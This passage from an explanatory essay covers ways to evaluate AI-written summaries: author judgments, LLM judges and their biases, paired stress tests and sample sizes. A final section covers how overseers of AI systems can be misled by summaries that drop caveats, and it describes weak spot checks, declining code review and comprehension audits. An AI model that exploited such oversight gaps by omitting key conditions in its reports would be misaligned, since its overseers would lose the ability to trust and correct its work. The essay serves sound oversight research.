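Authors may also be unfairly hard on machines. Nelson suggests that researchers see writing abstracts as their own job, so when they know a model wrote a rival version, they will find fault with its phrasing and structure even if it has no real errors. Nelson also describes "Gell-Mann amnesia", the tendency to notice a source's mistakes about one's own field and then trust the same source on everything else. This partly supports asking authors. If outsiders are too trusting because they can't see the mistakes, an author's harsher verdict may be more accurate.

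Pride can have the opposite effect when a summary exaggerates. Leaving out "in mice" makes a finding sound more important, so its author has little reason to complain. The promotional language in the authors' one-sentence summaries suggests that they may be tempted to accept such exaggeration. An evaluator can reduce this temptation by asking about each condition separately, for example "Does the summary say that the subjects were mice?"

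Authors can also miss omissions because they know the text well. If a summary leaves out a condition, the author may supply it from memory without noticing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that authors are well suited to judging accuracy but may not be the best judges of other qualities. Outsiders are needed to judge whether a summary is clear to someone who doesn't know the text.

Few authors take part in such studies, so one strict or lenient author can shift the result. Four writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories in *Reading Subtext*.

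### A fairer test with authors

Most of these problems have practical remedies. An evaluator can combine them in one procedure:

1. Before seeing any summaries, the author writes the central claim in one or two sentences, with its conditions, and marks the passages that express it. The author also lists any facts that the claim depends on.
2. A second expert, who has not discussed the text with the author, reads it and writes the claim independently.
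3. The two compare their versions. If the text doesn't support something in the author's version, the evaluator removes it from the reference claim.
4. Another person in the field writes a summary under the same instructions and length limit as the models.
5. The evaluator removes all labels, gives the summaries the same formatting and puts them in random order.
6. The author and the second expert separately record whether each summary states the claim and each condition, and mark any other errors.
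7. Both then guess which summary a person wrote.

If the author writes the claim before reading any summaries, it is harder for them to change the standard after seeing one they like or dislike. Marking the passages that state the claim keeps it tied to the text. In the parking essay, an author who wrote "keep the minimums permanently" would have to mark a passage that says so, and would find only the sentence about buses.

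The human-written summary provides a baseline for the machine scores. Neither *Reading Subtext* nor the environmental health study had one. In *Reading Subtext*, writers gave full marks for faithfulness to only 44 percent of GPT-4's summaries, but without a baseline, this could mean either that GPT-4 summarized poorly or that most people would also struggle to summarize the stories faithfully. The author's own abstract is a poor substitute because the author will recognize it at once.

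*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared summaries by ten specialists with those by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The human summaries scored slightly higher overall, though not on every part of the rating scale, and Sonnet's came close. Without the human scores, a reader could not tell whether Sonnet's were good or bad.

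The same study suggests that removing labels doesn't fully hide who wrote a summary. Specialists identified the human summary in 64 percent of 50 attempts, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four. They ranked it first in 52 percent of cases, which may partly reflect better content and partly a liking for human work.

This is why the procedure ends with a guess. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) also studies how readers' beliefs about a summary's origin affect their ratings, whether or not those beliefs are correct. If raters give lower marks to human summaries that they mistake for machine ones, prejudice may be the reason. But the evaluator should also ask raters why they made each guess, because a rater who finds an error may conclude from it that a machine wrote the summary, and then the low mark is deserved. In the headache study, only reviewers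 who guessed correctly mentioned mistakes typical of AI as a clue.

The second expert is most useful when the two verdicts differ.

| Author's verdict | Second expert's verdict | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim lost | Claim kept | Whether the author is relying on something that the text doesn't say, or the expert missed a specialist distinction |
| Claim kept | Claim lost | Whether the author filled in a missing condition from memory or accepted a flattering exaggeration |

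In both cases, the evaluator should reread the marked passages before deciding, and should publish the number of disagreements with the final scores. If experts often understand a text differently from its author, the writing may be unclear, and errors in the summary shouldn't be attributed entirely to the summarizer.

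## Choosing measures and testing them before use

An author can judge only a few summaries, so most evaluators will also need a measure that is practical for larger numbers of them. The table compares the main options, including large language models used as judges.

| Measure | What it needs | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Source and summary, plus a reference claim for the reversed test | Unsupported statements; a missing thesis, if reversed | A buried thesis; a lost condition, unless tested separately | Lowest |
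| Question-based | Questions with agreed answers | Lost facts; false beliefs about the author's position | Anything the questions leave out | Low with a model, high with human readers |
| Argument-structure | A source with its argument marked up | Lost reasons; a changed balance in a debate | A lost thesis, if averaged with other roles | High for each new text |
| LLM judge | A prompt, and preferably a reference claim | Most kinds of error, if the prompt names them | Many omissions; errors that match the model's own beliefs | Low |
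| Author-judged | A willing author | Subtle misreadings | Conditions the author supplies from memory; flattering exaggeration | Highest |

For most arguments, a sensible minimum is to check every summary for the reference claim and each of its conditions, and to have people read a random sample of the summaries. Argument-structure measures are worth the extra work when readers need the author's reasons or the balance of a debate.

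### Prompting an LLM judge

An LLM judge receives a source, one or more summaries and instructions for grading. An evaluator can change what the judge checks by rewriting the prompt, but can easily write one that ignores the central claim. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gives two typical prompts, neither of which has the judge identify what the document argues. The first has the judge choose which of two summaries is "better overall", and the second adds accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria.

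LLM judges are also bad at noticing what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations. The notes in each pair differed by a single error, a fact that was removed, added or altered. With eight versions of a general judging prompt, judges scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94 percent of the pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50 to 63 percent of the pairs with omissions. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50 percent. Asking the judges whether anything important was missing helped only slightly.

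Having the model list the facts from the consultation and then check each one against the note helped more. The better of two such methods caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the good ones. The best of the eight general prompts caught 8.3 percent at a similar rate of false alarms. The new method also gave the model more room to reason, which accounts for some of the gain. In a separate analysis, Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list and the rest to asking the model to mark each fact as present or absent.

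For an argument, the list can be very short. An evaluator could prompt the judge in three steps:

1. Show it only the source and ask for the central claim and its conditions. If there is already a reference claim, use that instead.
2. Show it only the summary and ask what a reader would think the author argues for, and under what conditions.
3. Ask whether the summary states the claim, then whether it states each condition, with a quotation to support each "yes".

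Keeping the first two steps separate prevents the summary from influencing how the model reads the source. The evidence for this approach comes from medical facts, so an evaluator should test it on arguments before relying on it.

Some models accept even summaries that reverse the conclusion. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) describes a Korean case in which the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. One small model accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court. Another accepted a summary that had the right conclusion but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal.

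Scoring each quality separately makes such failures easier to find. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, an LLM judge answers a set of questions with scores from 1 to 10, and a small trained model turns the scores into a verdict. On news summaries in eight languages, this method averaged 74.9 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 70.1 percent for a plain prompt. The method also learned from labeled English examples, so the questions alone may not explain the gain.

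The best model for judging summaries can also differ from one quality to another. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Qwen 2.5's scores correlated best with people's scores for the faithfulness of English summaries (0.67), while GPT-4o's correlated best for completeness (0.74). This is another reason to score the central claim separately.

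### Biases to control

LLM judges respond to features unrelated to quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74 percent of the time, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57 percent of the time.

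Swapping the order of the two summaries also changed the winner in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favored the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues reduced these inconsistencies by 44 to 65 percent by having the judge analyze both summaries for each quality first and letting it answer "equal". The judges then answered "equal" so often that the same summary won in both orders in only 9 to 29 percent of comparisons. A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but could never identify the better summary, and the study did not test whether the new verdicts agreed better with people's. Scoring each summary on its own against a reference claim avoids the problem of order.

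Models differ in how they judge their own summaries. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries and Llama 3.1 underrated its own, while Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model they could check. Since an evaluator can't predict the direction of the bias, the safest choice is a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the summaries.

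A judge may also rely on its prior knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges that graded answers against a supplied reference answer. The judges often ignored the reference when researchers replaced it with one that conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, but this problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched that knowledge. A judge might likewise accept a softened version of an unpopular thesis because it sounds more plausible, which is another reason to test judges on texts that argue against accepted opinion.

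### Letting a judge answer "ambiguous"

Some summaries have no single correct verdict because they are ambiguous. "The city should not abolish parking minimums because they raise rents" could mean that higher rents are the author's reason for keeping the minimums, which the parking essay contradicts. It could also mean that higher rents are not a good enough reason to abolish them, which fits the essay.

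In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) labeled such cases "ambiguous." Linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and 131 of them (17 percent) were labeled ambiguous after expert review. When the researchers removed these sentences, every judging method they tested agreed more closely with the human labels.

One study tried to detect ambiguity automatically by assigning several copies of a model opposing views on whether a summary was faithful and having them debate. A model that read the arguments then identified ambiguous sentences with a balanced accuracy of 71.4 percent. Asking one model for a verdict 41 times and looking for a near-even split reached 52 percent, barely better than chance, so a judge's inconsistency is a poor sign of ambiguity.

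An evaluator should let the judge answer "ambiguous" and have a person check each summary marked that way. These summaries should stay in the results as a separate category, because dropping them would make the judge look more accurate and could hide the fact that a summarizer often writes unclear claims.

### Testing a measure with pairs

Before trusting any measure, an evaluator should check that its score falls when a summary gets worse. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set five conditions for a good measure of factual accuracy:

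- Its scores fall between those of an unrelated summary and a correct one.
- Its scores drop as the number of errors rises.
- It responds to different types of error.
- It works on different kinds of text.
- It agrees with human judgments.

One study tested ten metrics by adding one, two or three errors to correct summaries. Some failed badly. On one-sentence news summaries, scores on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, rose slightly as certain errors accumulated. A related metric, ROUGE-L, gave the same score when "increased" became "decreased" in a sentence about Scotland's renewable energy, so it could also miss a reversed thesis.

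*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses 889 pairs, each consisting of a news summary and a copy that a person edited slightly to introduce one error. The table shows results for the 693 pairs in which the researchers specified the type of error. The first column gives the share of pairs in which the metric scored the faulty summary lower. The second gives the chance that a randomly chosen original summary outscored a randomly chosen faulty one, which may come from a different article.

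| Metric | Correct within pairs | Correct across all summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| QuestEval | 78.6% | 62.0% |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 55.9% |

The columns differ because some articles produce higher scores than others. Suppose one article's correct summary scores 0.9 and its faulty summary 0.8, while another article's score 0.5 and 0.4. The metric ranks both pairs correctly, but any pass mark that rejects both faulty summaries also rejects the correct summary that scored 0.5. An evaluator needs a high figure in the first column to compare two summaries of the same text, and in the second to accept or reject single summaries.

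BUMP's error types cover wrong actions, people, things, times, places and pronouns, but not a lost thesis. To test for a lost thesis, an evaluator can build pairs of summaries that differ only in the sentence that states the central claim. For the parking essay, every version below continues with "Buses now run every 25 minutes. In this city, 70 percent of residents drive to work."

| Version | First sentence | Does the essay support it? |
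|---|---|---|
| Correct | The city should not abolish parking minimums until buses run every ten minutes. | Yes |
| Reversed | The city should abolish parking minimums even before buses run every ten minutes. | No |
| Stripped of its condition | The city should not abolish parking minimums, which apply to every new home. | Not on a strict reading |
| Replaced by a concession | Parking minimums raise rents and add about $30,000 to each apartment's building cost. | Yes |

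Each first sentence has 13 words, so a bias toward longer summaries can't affect the result. The usual entailment check should reject the reversed version, but there is no reason to expect it to score the correct version above the concession.

The evaluator pairs the correct version with each faulty one, repeats this for many texts and calculates a separate result for each error:

preference rate = (pairs in which the correct summary scores higher + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

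Suppose a measure gets all 50 reversed pairs right, 30 of the 50 pairs with a lost condition, and 25 of the 50 with a concession. It can't detect the concession at all, even though its overall rate is 70 percent. The 30 correct answers on lost conditions could also be luck, because a measure needs at least 33 out of 50 to do significantly better than guessing.

A fourth kind of pair should state the correct claim in two different wordings. A measure should give both wordings nearly the same score, but the stress tests of entailment metrics showed that this is hard to achieve.

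A person should read every edited summary. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove all trace of a fact from a medical note, 44 percent of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An evaluator should also keep the pairs in which the score doesn't change. *Beyond Scores* (2026) kept only pairs whose rating changed, which suits a study of how two judges work internally. A test of accuracy that did the same would discard the cases in which the measure missed the edit.

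A measure needs to pass a paired test, but it also needs a trial on real summaries that people have labeled. In GO FIGURE, BERTScore fell as the researchers added errors to summaries of conversations, but it had almost no correlation (0.03) with the errors in real machine summaries of similar conversations.

### How far human raters agree

Human labels are also uncertain. Parkington, Joseph and colleagues give an extreme example.

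In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (2026), four experienced researchers read ten studies of virtual-reality exercise for depression and then rated 47 unlabeled summaries written by people or GPT-5. They gave each summary one score from 0 to 10 for overall quality and accuracy. The reliability of the four raters' average was 0.06, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement (95 percent confidence interval −0.47 to 0.43).

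Experts may still be able to agree about summaries under other conditions. The average ratings for the four sources were all between 6.95 and 8.06, and reliability is low when items are similar in quality. With a single score, one rater can also reward detail while another rewards brevity.

Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. In the study by Min and colleagues, agreement among three raters (measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa) was 0.58 when they looked for factual errors and 0.79 when they checked whether a summary contained given key facts. The 0.79 may be too high because the raters had seen a model's answer to each question. Min and colleagues also rechecked an earlier dataset whose raters had seen one model's verdict, and 95 percent of the wrong labels matched it. Raters should therefore record their own answers before seeing a model's.

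Unreliable ratings limit how good any measure can appear. If the errors in the ratings are random, even a perfect measure can't be expected to correlate with them above a certain level:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the ratings)

For the psychiatry ratings, the highest correlation a measure could be expected to reach is √0.06, or about 0.24. At the top of the confidence interval, it is √0.43, or about 0.66. A measure that correlated with these ratings at 0.2 could therefore be excellent or nearly worthless. ARC's correlation of about 0.5 with legal experts also looks better given that the experts agreed only moderately with each other.

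However, a measure can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, either by sharing their biases or by matching a majority vote that is more reliable than any one rater. A better question can also increase agreement among the raters. They should agree far more on "Does the summary say that the author would accept abolition once buses run every ten minutes?" than on "How good is this summary?"

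### How many summaries to check

Finding no errors in a small sample proves little. If 2 percent of a system's summaries lose the central claim, the chance of finding no such error in a random sample is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each summary. To say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 2 percent, an evaluator needs a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

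- 0.98^148 = 0.0503, which is just too high
- 0.98^149 = 0.0493, which is low enough

About 150 summaries without an error are enough to suggest that the true error rate is no higher than about 2 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of summaries gives roughly this upper limit (3 ÷ 150 = 2 percent). Zarei and colleagues similarly note that one of their own results, no failures in 117 cases, still allows a true rate near 2.5 percent.

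Each error in the sample raises the number of summaries needed to support the same statement, to 236 with one error and 313 with two. The evaluator should choose the sample size beforehand, because adding summaries until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

The calculation assumes that the summaries are independent and that the checkers find every error. Ten summaries of each of 15 essays don't count as 150 independent cases, because a confusing essay may cause the same error ten times. Checkers may also miss errors. Fox and colleagues' better method detected only about 37 percent of them. At that detection rate, 150 summaries with no detected error show only that the true error rate is below about 5.4 percent (2 percent ÷ 0.37).

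False alarms also matter. If 50 of 1,000 summaries had lost the claim, a judge that performed as that method did on medical notes would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 59, so roughly three in four flags would be mistaken. Such a judge can help people decide which summaries to read first, but counting its flags would not show how many summaries had lost the claim.

### A protocol

An evaluator can combine these precautions in five steps:

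1. **Choose the texts.** Draw them at random from the material that people will really summarize, and use one summary per text. If opinion pieces and research papers need separate error rates, each group needs its own full sample. Set aside other texts for testing the measures.
2. **Seal the reference claims.** Finish them before anyone sees a summary. Store a dated copy that the summarizer's developers can't read or change, along with the definition of an error and any weights or pass marks.
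3. **Score the summaries.** Remove the systems' names and use only measures that passed the paired tests. Record separate results for the claim, each condition, faithfulness and coverage.
4. **Adjudicate.** Have two people who haven't seen the scores check every summary in the sample against its reference claim. A third person settles disagreements and may decide that a summary is ambiguous.
5. **Report the results.** Give the number of texts, the errors of each type, the upper limit on the error rate and the raters' agreement before discussion. Include the prompts, the model versions and the results of the paired tests. Count ambiguous summaries both ways: if a sample of 150 has no clear errors but four ambiguous summaries, the upper limit is 2 percent without them and 6 percent with them.

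## Relying on summaries to oversee AI systems

An organization can spend weeks testing a summarizer before relying on it, but a person overseeing AI systems may have only minutes to act on a summary. A research manager approves a result after reading a model's account of the experiments, an engineer accepts new code after reading a description of it, and an investigator reads one page about thousands of logged actions. None of them has read the source, so they can't tell if the summary has lost the central claim.

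Researchers call the wider problem of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided "scalable oversight". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI work will overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. They cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" here means that the AI completes most of a task and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. They also quote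 OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Suppose an AI agent tests a new safety filter and writes a 60-page report concluding that the company should use the filter only in English until someone has tested it in other languages. The summary correctly states that the filter blocked 98 percent of harmful requests and caused almost no delay, but it omits the restriction to English. A manager who reads only the summary then approves a worldwide launch.

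### Three early experiments

Books are a useful test of scalable oversight because a person needs hours to read one before judging a summary of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize books in layers. The model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. During training, people judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which was a set of earlier summaries in every layer after the first. Having people read entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of feedback.

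For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from one to seven. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a six, but the model's summaries were on average much worse than human ones. Wu and colleagues also asked about accuracy, coverage, coherence and abstraction. They did not measure whether a summary kept a book's central claim, and the books used for training were mostly novels, which rarely have a thesis.

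Examples from Wu and colleagues show how building summaries from other summaries can lose a central claim. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also describe how a theme such as growing resentment can develop through small details across a whole book. Each detail may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the theme never reaches the final summary.

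A short calculation shows how losses can accumulate. Assume that each of four layers keeps the central claim with probability 0.95, that the layers succeed or fail independently, and that a later layer can't restore a claim that an earlier one lost. The probability that the claim survives is then:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

Each layer loses the claim only 5 percent of the time, but about 19 percent of the final summaries have lost it. To keep the total loss to 5 percent, each layer would have to preserve the claim 98.7 percent of the time.

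Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If a few badly written texts cause nearly all the failures, the layers will tend to fail on the same texts, and the survival rate could approach 95 percent. The rate could also fall below 81 percent if an early fault makes later ones more likely. Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect this, because the higher layers worked from the model's own summaries, which differed from the text it had seen in training. The 0.95 may also be too high for a claim that no single passage states. If the filter report mentions other languages only in brief remarks across ten chapters, all ten chapter summaries could reasonably leave those remarks out.

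In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in a summary. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Reviewers looked for flaws either alone or with up to eight critiques. They found flaws in 54 percent of the model-written summaries without critiques and 78 percent with them. Reviewing with critiques took only slightly longer.

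The extra flaws could have been false alarms, so Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without. The summary writers judged about the same share of the reviewers' comments valid in both conditions (71 and 73 percent), so the critiques did not make reviewers noticeably more careless.

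Most of the model's critiques were about omissions, which a person who reads only the summary can't see. But every short summary omits a lot, so finding something missing is easy. An overseer needs a critique that identifies the missing thesis or condition. The study did not score central claims, and it could hardly have done so, because each summary covered only a single aspect. Even with critiques, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

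Bowman and colleagues asked whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable assistant. Participants answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialized exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words and had a five-minute limit, so participants had to learn about the story mostly from the model.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
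|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |

The results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues removed one unusually strong participant from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer normally would not.

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study noted that the model was better with facts than with interpretation, and one gave "What was the story's message" as an example of a question that led it to make things up. The study did not score questions about a text's main point separately. To check facts, participants asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the story. A message that the story only implies is harder to check this way.

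In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly after longer conversations. The researchers suggest that participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy works less well as models come to know everything their overseers know. It also doesn't explain the gains on the stories, where participants could check the text.

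### Whether people check, and what they find

Reading the source after the summary may not correct a false impression. In the larger of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

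Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one claim in GPT-4's explanation may have taken this as support for its conclusion. Another possible explanation is that questions that mislead GPT-4 also mislead people who search the web. Only ten people did the task without seeing an AI answer, too few to distinguish between these explanations. These ten were right 73 percent of the time, about the same as the others, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment.

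The experiment tested answers to questions, not summaries, but a manager who reads the filter summary and then looks through the report is in a similar position. The manager can confirm the 98 percent figure by finding it on page 12, but this doesn't confirm the impression that the filter is ready for worldwide use.

People may also feel little need to check. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a tool that helps researchers review the scientific literature and requires their approval at three points. Of the 63 people who used it for about 15 minutes, 35 percent reported high trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", and 30 percent reported low trust. Islam and colleagues say these attitudes don't show that anyone would skip a check. Some participants may have meant that the three required approvals were enough. The study also didn't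 measure the tool's accuracy, so the trust could have been justified. But a user can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, so a record of approvals doesn't prove that anyone read the evidence.

Writing style is a poor guide to which summaries need checking. Akpinar and colleagues asked 33 readers with backgrounds in machine learning or related subjects whether abstracts were human-written, model-written, or human-written and then edited by a model. Their guesses were no better than chance. They identified only 3 of 33 model-written abstracts and judged 20 to be human-written. The model was small (Llama 3.1 8B), and a newer one would probably be no easier to recognize.

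The study examined who wrote an abstract, not whether it misrepresented the paper. But if readers can't recognize a model's writing, they won't know when the "source" they are checking is a machine summary unless it is labeled. Labels may not make readers more careful, though. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the model-written abstracts was 0.54 when readers knew their origin and 0.51 when they didn't.

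Evidence from software projects suggests that reviewers are already less attentive. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organizations that publish AI software. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for the rest. Reviewers still formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without detected AI use, so counting approvals is not enough to detect this decline. The figures don't prove that reviewers understand less, because comments per line can also fall when people submit more code, and regular contributors were submitting almost three times as much.

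### Summaries that change decisions

An overseer needs to know whether reading the summary leads to the same decision as reading the source. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this with financial documents from 100 large US companies. They had models compress about 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of investor calls to roughly 4 percent of their length. Two other models then read either the source or the summary and rated the outlook for the company's shares as bad, neutral or good.

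When models read a plain summary instead of the original, their decision changed for 31.5 percent of the filings and 24.9 percent of the calls. Models sometimes change their answers even when the text is the same, so Lee and colleagues also had them read the original again. That changed the decision for 7.0 percent of the filings and 5.7 percent of the calls, so most of the changes came from the summaries.

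The summaries often left out material that qualified the main results. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added omitted context back to the filing summaries that had changed a decision, the original decision returned in 37 percent of cases. Adding the same number of routine or randomly chosen facts restored it in only 16 to 19 percent. In one call, managers at the defense company Lockheed Martin described a major opportunity as fluid and not yet possible to quantify. A summary that mentioned the opportunity without that warning would make the company's prospects look better than its managers had claimed.

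Because models made the decisions, these rates don't show how often a human analyst would decide differently, but they are directly relevant to AI agents that pass summaries to one another. Lee and colleagues also measured agreement with the decision based on the full source, which isn't necessarily the right one. For oversight, however, even a change for the better is a problem if the person who approved it doesn't know what the source supported.

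### How much a spot check catches

The usual safeguard is to compare a few summaries with their sources. Suppose 4 of 200 summaries are distorted and an overseer checks 20 chosen at random. The first distorted summary has a 180 in 200 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 179 in 199 chance, and so on:

chance of missing all four = 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 = 0.65

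The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 35 percent. The overseer would need to check 87 to raise that chance to 90 percent.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the overseer recognizes every distorted summary in it. In Saunders and colleagues' study, unaided reviewers found 27 percent of planted flaws, and reviewers with critiques found 45 percent. If overseers detected distortions at the first rate, the chance would drop from 35 to about 10 percent; at the second, it would drop to about 17 percent. These figures are only illustrations because the reviewers were looking for other kinds of flaw, but reading 20 sources carefully may be more useful than skimming 40.

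### Remedies and their costs

Reading randomly chosen sources is the most dependable remedy, but it takes the most work. It can reveal any kind of error, including omissions, even when nobody knows what to look for. To limit the work, an overseer can reasonably read every source behind an irreversible decision and a random sample of the others. An overseer who settles on the reference claim before looking at the summary is also less likely to simply confirm what the summary says.

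Linking each statement to its supporting passage takes much less work. Participants in Islam and colleagues' study asked for such links, and Wu and colleagues note that a reader can trace an isolated fact through the layers of summary to the original text. But links only help readers check what the summary contains. In the filter example, both figures could link to the right pages, but no link would lead readers to the missing warning about other languages. An overseer should therefore also ask for the passages that state the report's conclusion and its limits, and read the paragraphs around them. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort at the most consequential checkpoints, for example by making the user open a cited source before approving.

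A second model can write an independent summary, and a person can read the source when the two summaries disagree. Lee and colleagues found that summaries of the same document by different models led to the same decision only about 75 percent of the time, so a person would have to read roughly a quarter of such documents. Both models may also drop the same caveat, so agreement doesn't prove that the summaries are accurate.

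The same study compared several ways to improve summaries. The table shows the share of decisions that changed and the total cost of running the models.

| Method | Filings changed | Calls changed | Cost for filings | Cost for calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | $6.69 | $3.83 |
| Prompt to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% | $8.06 | $3.82 |
| Two models' summaries merged | 25.6% | 21.7% | $9.76 | $6.52 |
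| Choice between two summaries after checking the source | 19.5% | 19.9% | $9.07 | $7.52 |

For filings, a better prompt helped more than adding a second model, and cost less. The last method used an AI agent to look up the points on which two summaries differed and choose the one that the source supported better. Its advantage over the better prompt was small enough to be chance. Asking for accuracy in general had backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study of research summaries, so naming what the summary must keep may work better. None of the methods came close to the 6 or 7 percent of decisions that changed on rereading, though each cost only a few cents per document.

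An overseer can also have a model answer questions from the source alone and quote its evidence, as an LLM judge can. For the filter report, one question might be "What does the report recommend, and under what conditions?" Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study similarly found it useful to ask for specific facts before asking for help with the whole question, and one said this kept false answers from influencing them.

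Knowing what to ask is difficult. In Recchia and colleagues' larger experiment, half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73 percent of the time, and those without the questions were right 74 percent of the time. Experts thought only about 40 percent of GPT-4's questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A short standard list of questions written by people who know the work is likely to be better. It should cover the conclusion, its conditions, and any result that counts against it.

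Questions can test the overseer as well as the summary. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits" for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent experts would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it. The people responsible would then have to explain it at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could.

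Nobody has tried these audits yet, and they would be expensive. The auditors would need expert knowledge and long-term access to a company's confidential work. Audits are also much better at detecting widespread problems than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

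Audits could also miss a misleading summary. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to prepare, as long as they come to understand the work themselves. If the auditors and the staff both learned about an experiment from the same faulty summary, the staff's answers would match what the auditors expected. At least one auditor should therefore work from the original results.

### The case for optimism

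Without a summary, people would often read nothing. Bodkin and colleagues found that, in some recent periods, people reviewed fewer than 30 percent of the code changes from accounts that submitted very large numbers of them, often with automated tools. Even imperfect summaries of the unreviewed changes would be an improvement, provided that they didn't replace the reviews people still do.

An overseer could find many more serious problems by reading summaries than by spending the same time on full reports. Suppose 10 of 200 reports describe a problem that should stop a project, and an overseer has time to read either 20 full reports or all 200 summaries. Reading 20 randomly chosen reports would uncover one of the problems on average. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of preserving the problem, reading all the summaries would uncover an average of 9.5. Even if the summaries preserved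 only half of the problems, the overseer would find five. These estimates assume that overseers recognize a problem whenever they read about it, and that summaries of the problem reports are as reliable as the others.

Models can also help find the omissions that remain. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even when critiquing their own summaries, which were harder to fault than those of smaller models. But they found no clear sign that models were getting closer to explaining every flaw they could detect.

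A good summary can be more useful than its source. Lee and colleagues tested summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share prices. Their method of choosing between two summaries improved a measure of forecasting accuracy by 8.3 percent over the full documents, while plain summaries made it worse. This is one result from one product, but it suggests that a text can be shortened without losing anything that matters to the reader.

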